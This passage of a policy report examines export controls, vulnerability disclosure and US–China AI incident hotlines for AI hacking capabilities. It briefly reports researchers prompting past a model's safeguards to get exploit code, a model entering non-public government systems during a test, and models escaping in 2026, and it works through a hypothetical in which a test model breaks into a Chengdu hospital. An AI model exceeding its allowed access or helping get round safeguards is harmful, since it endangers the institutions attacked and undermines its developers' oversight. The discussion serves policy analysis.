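To check a trusted access program, a treaty body could examine the list of users and how the developer vetted them. It couldn't read the users' requests, because those would reveal unfixed flaws in the systems of banks and power companies.

Discoveries are the hardest to audit because outsiders don't know how many flaws a state has found. Public records sometimes reveal that a state is withholding them. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future noticed that China's national database of flaws, which usually listed them sooner than the American one, was slow to list some of the most dangerous. The next year the firm found that the database's operators had changed the publication dates to hide the delay. States could also register a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw when they find it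 and reveal the details after it is fixed, which would show how long they had kept it secret. But a state that wanted to keep a flaw for an attack would not register it.

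## Can export controls slow the spread of these capabilities?

When a developer offers a model only to trusted users, it chooses those users itself, whereas export controls give that decision to a government. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item abroad, and officials can refuse it or attach conditions. Governments have tried three times to apply export controls to hacking tools or to AI models that can do the same job. The first attempt covered spyware in 2013, and the second covered model weights in January 2025. In the third, in June 2026, the United States tried to control who could use a model over the internet.

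### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The United States, Russia and most of Europe are members, but China and Israel are not. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls on "intrusion software".

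The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also extract or change data, or make a program leave its normal path and run outside instructions. The members controlled the systems and programs used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not intrusion software itself.

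Security researchers objected that this described much of their work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove to the software's maker that the flaw is real. An explanation of how that exploit works is knowledge for developing intrusion software, so a researcher could need a licence to warn a maker in another country. A company could need one to discuss an attack with its foreign staff. The definition also fitted some harmless programs, such as tools that repair other software while it runs.

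A US draft rule of May 2015 made the problem worse by requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that contained zero-day exploits. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The Commerce Department dropped the draft, and American negotiators asked the other members to change the text.

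In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technical knowledge would not apply to people who report flaws or respond to attacks. They also replaced "operation" with the narrower "command and control". The United States published its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Companies can send these tools to most countries without a licence, but they need one for most sales to government bodies in countries such as China and Russia. They also need one if they have reason to know the buyer will break into computers without permission.

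The revised control is a sensible rule for companies that sell spyware, but it works only if governments refuse licences. Italy licensed the Milan spyware firm Hacking Team to export to dozens of countries, then revoked the licence in 2016 after leaked files exposed the firm's customers. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists but is not a member, approved exports of the Pegasus spyware.

The control on intrusion software would have little effect on AI. General-purpose models are not specially designed to generate intrusion software, even if they do so very well. Free attack frameworks such as PentAGI come closer to the definition, but the control lists exempt software that anyone can download. A company that sold an AI agent built for attacks, however, would probably need a licence. The process was also slow: nearly eight years passed between the listing and the American rule, whereas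 the model that was best at attacking a simulated network in April 2026 had been overtaken by the end of that year.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control exports of the models themselves. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on 15 January 2025 and sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. It also created a category of controlled technology, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad.

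Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), companies based in listed allied countries could receive the weights without a licence if they kept them in a facility that met set security standards. The bureau (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced in data centres abroad that used controlled American chips. Fine-tuning the weights would not have removed them from control.

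The rule exempted open-weight models because nobody can contain a file once its developer has published it, but this let developers avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights. The rule also did not cover people who used a model online. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a foreign adversary may need only a publicly available service to get dangerous information from a model. The Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude through ordinary accounts and never had its weights.

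Accounts of what happened to the rule differ because BIS announced its end 18 months before changing the regulations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains. An interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded the earlier rule and states that BIS never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed ECCN 4E091.

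| Period | Was the control on weights in the regulations? | Did companies have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January to 13 May 2025 | Yes | Not yet; the deadline was 15 May |
| 13 May 2025 to 19 November 2026 | Yes | BIS had said it would not enforce it |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No | No |

As of December 2026, the United States has no general licence requirement written for model weights. The rule never operated, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

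### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

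At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports.

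The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a doctrine called deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer there, American law treats this as an export to France. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, confirmed that the order applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

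Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, but was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

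In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff for joint research and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards.

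### Is using a model online an export?

Before June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat a foreign customer's use of software on an American server as an export, as long as the customer didn't get the source code or the underlying technology. BIS took this position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The cloud industry relied on those opinions, and they were still on the BIS website in late June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also reports that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have little need for such a bill if BIS already had that power.

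Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export because the item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Companies call this an "is informed" letter, and BIS has sent them before, for example to Nvidia about chips for China.

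Mayer Brown found other problems besides the order's treatment of online access. If the order covered the models themselves, it was the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item. The military intelligence provision also applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order covered all foreigners.

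In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the 2018 act requires, before classifying the models as an emerging technology. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

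The government's concern was reasonable, even if its legal argument was doubtful. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a hosted model's weights stay in the United States while its abilities are available worldwide. An export law that covers only the weights would not cover foreign access to those abilities.

In November, BIS restricted remote access to computing power by controlling the supply of chips. Its new rule requires a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This was legally safer than declaring that using a distant chip is an export, because chips are physical goods that export law clearly covers. The same approach doesn't work for a hosted model, because nothing is shipped when a new customer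 opens an account.

### The voluntary review next to the compulsory order

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Donald Trump signed the much gentler executive order on voluntary testing. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

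The order states that its review section does not authorise compulsory licensing, but this did not stop the Commerce Department from using its separate export powers. Anthropic received the letter even though it had already given the government an early look at its models. Developers could reasonably conclude that volunteering does not protect them and that refusing might be worse. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

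*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

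A voluntary scheme also has gaps that aren't caused by secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it may miss dangerous models if big developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The 30-day limit is a serious concern because models' scores on AISI's cyber ranges kept rising as testers spent more on each attempt.

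### How much time could controls buy?

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. A control on closed models can therefore delay the spread of an ability by only months, unless China also restricts its developers. In June the delay was shorter because the ability that alarmed officials had already spread. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the code that exploited the single flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

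A delay of a few months still gives software companies time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model, though it helps power stations much less because they install fixes slowly. The delay helps only if defenders can use the model while attackers can't. The June order took both models away from everyone, so even American companies using Mythos 5 to secure their software had to stop for two weeks.

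Developers abroad can also shorten the delay through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Anthropic did not sell access in China, and by its account these companies had evaded that restriction, so a ban on foreign users would have added little. Checks on identity and unusual patterns of use would probably do more, but a hosted model that serves hundreds of millions of people will always produce many outputs that someone could copy.

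Chip controls work earlier, by making strong models harder to train. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 the Trump administration eased the policy for some chips, judging each licence application separately instead of normally refusing it. In November it tightened the rules on remote access and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought chips sent there were likely to be diverted. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

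The November rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If each chip performs an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 760 chips would take more than ten years to train a model that requires 10^26 FLOP. But if one attack like those in AISI's hardest test takes at most 84 chip-hours, the same chips could run about 6,500 attacks in a month. The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a leading model on rented chips but does almost nothing to prevent attacks that use a finished model.

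It is hard to tell how well chip controls have worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and changes in American policy make a before-and-after comparison less useful. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite four years of restrictions, which critics take as a sign of failure. Supporters reply that the developers would be closer still, or ahead, if they could buy chips freely. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would eventually make the controls less effective.

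### Was the June order worth its cost?

Supporters can point out that closing a hosted service is one of the few restrictions that take effect immediately. The Commerce Department got two of the world's strongest models taken offline within hours, without having to wait for a new law or proof of harm, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so a more general way around Fable 5's safeguards could have given the public something close to Mythos 5. In the two and a half weeks that followed, the government got a better classifier and several commitments it had no power to demand under the executive order.

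Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official also attributed the order to Anthropic's handling of the weakness. According to Semafor, the government was also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Keeping technology from China is a much more familiar use of export controls, and officials could have addressed that concern by restricting the particular partner.

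The strongest criticism is that the order's scope didn't match the danger. The government had shown Anthropic evidence of one narrow technique, and other models on public sale could do what it unlocked. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model that nobody can trick. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter" and noted that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. An order with no published criteria is hard to tell from a punishment, even if the officials behind it acted in good faith.

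Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication, so an order like this one bars many of the engineers who build and secure a model from working on it. A foreign intelligence service can still get access by buying a stolen account or paying an American to open one.

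Much of the harm fell on defenders in allied countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that their cyber capabilities suffered when they lost access to the models. The first list of approved users contained only American institutions, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. A German hospital group or bank that had built its defences around an American model learned that it could lose access on a Friday evening without warning.

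Such customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off. Lawfare notes that Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates already build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, argues that every unpredictable interruption pushes more governments and companies towards Chinese models. If that happens, export controls could leave the United States with less influence over how other countries use AI and fewer chances to spot misuse.

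Critics have the better case against this order, but few of them argue that governments should have no power to stop a release, and that argument is weaker. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent legal process. War on the Rocks calls for the kind of formal review body that the executive order left out.

### What a multilateral version would need

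If only the United States restricts a model, foreign customers can buy from a developer elsewhere. A group of countries could restrict some of those alternatives too, but its members would first have to agree on which models to control. A training threshold goes out of date quickly, so a shared test of cyber ability would work better. The American test is classified, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but other governments can't use it unless the United States shares it. The members would have to exchange test tasks in secret but publish the level of ability at which a model needs a licence, so that companies know what to expect.

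The group would also need to decide whether online access counts as an export, and write that into law. It could let defenders in member countries use a controlled model without individual licences, as long as their own government had vetted them. Similarly, the American rule on intrusion software exempts most friendly countries, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have let allied companies hold weights in secure facilities. Researchers who report flaws would need an exemption from the start, since the Wassenaar members took four years to add one.

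Wassenaar is poorly suited to such a scheme. It decides by consensus, so Russia can block any new control, and China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models, isn't a member. In 2024 the United States and several allies worked around Russia by adopting matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. The United States then waived its licence requirement for exports of those items to countries with equivalent rules. The same method could produce common rules for hosted models fairly quickly, because most of the companies that run the strongest ones are American.

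Export controls would do little about open-weight models without China's cooperation. A group of allies could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, but Chinese developers could publish a similar one a few months later. China has its own reasons to worry about criminals and militants downloading a model that can break into power companies. But it also gains customers and influence from publishing strong models, and American chip controls give it little reason to help enforce American rules. Its government would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips, which the chip controls are meant to prevent.

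## What can warnings and incident hotlines achieve?

China would give up much less by promising to warn other governments about dangerous incidents than by agreeing to export controls, because its developers could still train and publish whatever models they like. China and the United States made such a promise in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack and help the victims recover sooner, but it would not restrain a government that wants to attack.

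### Why governments accept warnings more easily than limits

Hotlines and advance notices are confidence-building measures. *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) argues that such measures show a rival what a military activity is for without changing the balance of power. A government can therefore accept them without fearing it will end up weaker. It also doesn't have to define a cyber weapon or let inspectors in, because it chooses what to reveal in each notice, so the other side can't tell whether a notice is complete.

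The usual model for such warnings is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre near a border that involved more than 25,000 troops. The notices were voluntary, but the rules became stricter over the following decades. By 2011 states had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and could hold only a limited number of large exercises a year.

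Troops are hard to hide, so neighbours could often tell if a state had moved them without giving notice. Borghard and Lonergan quote the researcher Herbert Lin, who finds no equivalent in cyberspace, where forces can prepare an attack with few visible signs. This would make it hard to check whether states were keeping a promise to announce tests of AI attack agents. A promise to report accidents would be easier to check, because an accident abroad has a victim who may notice it.

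### How earlier channels have worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy relied on a Western Union messenger to collect its telegrams. The next year the two governments set up a direct link that carried text, which gave leaders time to read and think before they answered.

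The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on their hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS Liberty, Washington used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Moscow might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. In a 1971 agreement, each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes an AI version of that agreement, which could also cover notices of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

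The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle routine notices between officials. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty that February but said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under an older agreement. According to the Kremlin, Russia sent one in November 2024, 30 minutes before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine. The centres have therefore kept working while relations have been very bad, probably partly because their staff use them all the time.

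In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended this system to cyber incidents. Their governments could use the risk reduction centres to ask about a suspicious intrusion, their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malware, and senior security officials got a direct phone line. In the autumn of 2016, during Russia's interference in the American election, Obama used the centres' link to tell Putin that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace. Borghard and Lonergan consider the effect uncertain, because they could not establish whether Russian hackers got into a small number of state election systems before or after the message. A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but in this case the United States believed Russia was acting on purpose.

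The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted its first cyber measures in 2013 and had 16 by 2016. Under these voluntary measures, members can share their views of threats, name contact points and ask each other for consultations. The first measures were in place when hackers cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015.

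The UN's directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024, includes many more states. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical expert for others to call about a cyber incident, and more than 110 had done so by mid-2025. The UN sends test messages to see who answers. For a country with no hotline to Washington or Beijing, the directory at least provides a name and number, but its publicly known uses so far have mainly been tests and exercises.

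### What China and the United States agreed

The two governments first held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI again in September 2026 during trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they announced a permanent dialogue and the incident channel.

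ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

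On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. The channel would let each government alert the other to serious incidents.

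A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public document explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a government's own models, which leaves other cases unclear. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack a hospital, China might not have to report the attack, or might not know about it.

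Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions in mind. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account of China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the talks who said that September had been too rushed for specifics. It suggests that the November session should define what counts as a major risk and settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

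It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. It mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the channel. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published five days later, still described the next round as due in November.

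The leaders' meeting produced two looser statements, but neither fills the gaps in the incident channel. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

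### A hospital in Chengdu, hour by hour

An American company testing a model's hacking skills could leave the test machines connected to the internet by mistake, and the model could get into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. A milder case has happened. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

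| Hour | What the American side knows | What the Chinese side knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company thinks the test is running normally. | Someone has logged in with an exposed password, and nobody notices. |
| 2 | Nothing has changed. | The laboratory system stops returning results. Doctors go back to paper and ambulances go elsewhere. |
| 4 | A monitor flags outgoing traffic and staff stop the test. They have the address of the machine the model reached, but not its owner's name. | Investigators trace the intruder to an American cloud company. It has worked faster than a human team could. |
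| 6 | The company identifies the hospital and calls the US government. | National officials are asking whether other hospitals will be next. |
| 7 | Washington sends a first notice. | Officials can compare the notice with the hospital's logs. |
| 24 | Washington sends a fuller account of the cause. | The hospital has restored its laboratory system. |

China is most at risk of misreading the incident between hours 4 and 7, when it knows about the damaged hospital and the American address but has no explanation. The US government doesn't learn of the incident until hour 6. The channel should therefore let the victim ask questions as well as receive warnings. If Beijing sent the address to Washington at hour 4, American officials could ask the cloud company which customer was using it, and might find the cause before the developer reported it.

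This timetable is optimistic, since the companies whose models escaped in 2026 mostly took days or months to recognise what had happened. California's SB 53 also gives developers as long as 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Even a prompt warning would probably arrive too late to prevent the damage. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) cites a review of more than 750 serious incidents, in which the fastest intruders took a median of 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the Pentagon and the Chinese military requires 48 hours' notice.

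A useful first notice would be short. It would include:

- when the incident began and whether the model is still active;
- a statement that the activity came from a test and that nobody had chosen the hospital as a target;
- the network addresses the model used and the machines it reached;
- any passwords it took, and anything it changed or left behind;
- what the sender doesn't know yet, and when the next notice will come;
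- a technical contact whom the hospital's staff can reach directly.

The hardest decision is how much to reveal about how the model got in. In this case it used an exposed password, which the company can safely describe. If it had used a zero-day vulnerability in widely sold software, a full explanation would give Chinese intelligence agencies an exploit that might also work on American hospitals. Without an explanation, the hospital could not be sure it had fixed the vulnerability. The sender could first get a temporary protection from the software's maker and pass it on, but this would take time.

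Chinese officials would also have good reason to doubt the notice, since a caught spy might tell the same story. The addresses and times in the notice would match the hospital's logs, but that would prove only that the sender knows who controlled the intruder, and a government behind a deliberate attack would know those details too. The notice would be more persuasive if it came before the hospital discovered the intrusion, or if the company let outside experts examine the complete test records afterwards. The company could send a cryptographic fingerprint of those records with the first notice, so that any later changes could be detected.

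Either side could exploit an incident hotline. An attacker could claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, to delay retaliation while the operation continued elsewhere. The recipient could publish the notice as a confession, demand compensation, or use the technical details to learn what the AI model can do. Senders who expect this will wait for their lawyers or say very little. A rule that a notice isn't an admission of legal responsibility would help, though it wouldn't prevent political embarrassment.

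### Which incidents should count?

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that China and the United States lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore misread a technical failure as an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of the argument. The Chengdu case supports this view, because an American official who thinks one hospital is too minor for the channel would stay silent during the hours when Beijing most needs an explanation.

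*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, provisionally recommends defining an AI incident as a single event in which a model's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Requiring a response of that scale would keep out trivial reports, but it might exclude the Chengdu case, because one hospital losing its laboratory system doesn't clearly need one. A lower threshold would work better for incidents that start in one country and affect the other, since those are the ones a rival could mistake for an attack.

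Karson and Koh also want governments to handle incidents that are clearly hostile and attributed to a state outside this channel, so that it doesn't fill up with accusations. But in the first hours of an incident, neither side may know whether it is hostile, so the channel would also have to accept questions about unexplained events.

### Competing designs

Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel limited to technical facts, with accusations and wider arguments about AI policy left to other talks. They would put civilians in charge because military contacts are often the first to suffer when relations worsen. They suggest that the State Department, which already hosts the nuclear risk reduction centre, run the American side with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models. The Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and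 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. Staff would exchange routine messages to keep the channel working.

In another IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a broader standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which U.S. and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Officials would develop shared definitions, exchange information, agree on procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian.

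Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks only partly support this claim. They have survived since 1998, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A similar dispute could stop an AI dialogue that includes the armed forces.

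The two designs fit together fairly well, since participants in the dialogue would write the rules and the channel's staff would apply them. Karson and Koh suggest placing the channel inside or beside a standing dialogue. A civilian channel should be able to keep operating when the dialogue is suspended, which is a reason to give it its own staff and written procedures.

The Chinese commentary calls for consequences when a side fails to report, which is harder to reconcile with a voluntary channel. Warnings are attractive because they avoid the problem of verification, but imposing consequences would require someone to show that a government knew about an incident and hid it. A penalty could also discourage a government from looking for incidents in its own laboratories. For these reasons, a voluntary channel looks like the better way to start.

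The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, is working on a much slower kind of warning. Its white paper argues that governments have put most of their effort into testing what models could do and much less into recording what attackers do with them. AI companies can see suspicious requests, security firms see break-ins and police see victims, but no one sees the whole chain of events. The Forum wants to combine what they see into shared maps of misuse, brief governments on them, and bring in countries left out of existing arrangements. It planned to publish the first map by November 2026.

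Such reports could help officials judge whether an incident is unusual, though they wouldn't help a hospital during an attack. Interpol, the international police organisation, warns in its contribution to the white paper that AI is often only one element in a wider crime, which makes national figures hard to compare. The reports will also miss a growing share of attacks, because attackers are moving to open-weight models.

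### Would Beijing answer?

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) makes the strongest case against relying on a US–China hotline. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's calls for several days. Around the time of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, the American defence secretary and top general could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China also refused the defence secretary's call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, although American officials thought the Defense Telephone Link was meant for such cases.

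Accounts differ on how quickly China responded to the United States after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In the Chengdu case, even a 12-hour delay would have left Washington without a reply until hour 19.

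Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this pattern. Many Chinese officials regard hotlines as seatbelts for speeders, believing they make the United States more willing to take risks near China's coast. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring call would reduce that leverage. Junior officials can't speak to a foreign government until the top leaders have decided what to say, which may take days.

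The main counterexample is from the autumn of 2020, when China feared that Trump would start a conflict before the election. The Pentagon learned of this fear through unofficial contacts between retired officers and scholars. General Mark Milley then called his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link to say that no attack was coming, and the call seems to have helped. China apparently welcomed it because it thought it was in danger and wanted information.

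That suggests Beijing would be more willing to talk about AI accidents than about American ships, at least when the victim is Chinese. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has warned about losing control of technology. The failure of a Chinese model in an American hospital would be a harder case, because officials in Beijing would have to report a Chinese company's embarrassing failure, and few of them could do so without permission from the top leadership.

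A text channel might reduce the delay. Ruhl has suggested that the recipient could acknowledge a message without formally replying, so a junior official could confirm that Beijing had received the warning while its leaders decided on an answer. Ruhl also sees China's neglect of hotlines as a reason to invest more in them, because Washington and Moscow had to build the habit of using them too. But they did so after a crisis that nearly led to nuclear war, and Beijing has not developed the habit in almost three decades of hotline agreements.

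Freeman and McFarland would continue the talks, but they advise Washington to assume that an official line may fail and to keep quieter contacts that are less likely to become targets when relations sour. In the Chengdu case, the developer's security staff might reach their counterparts at the hospital through an emergency team or a mutual contact long before the governments spoke. The two governments could also practise using the AI channel by exchanging messages daily, as operators of the 1963 link have done every hour. This would show whether anyone was at the other end, though not whether that person could reply in a crisis.

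## What could rival states agree to, and how would they enforce it?

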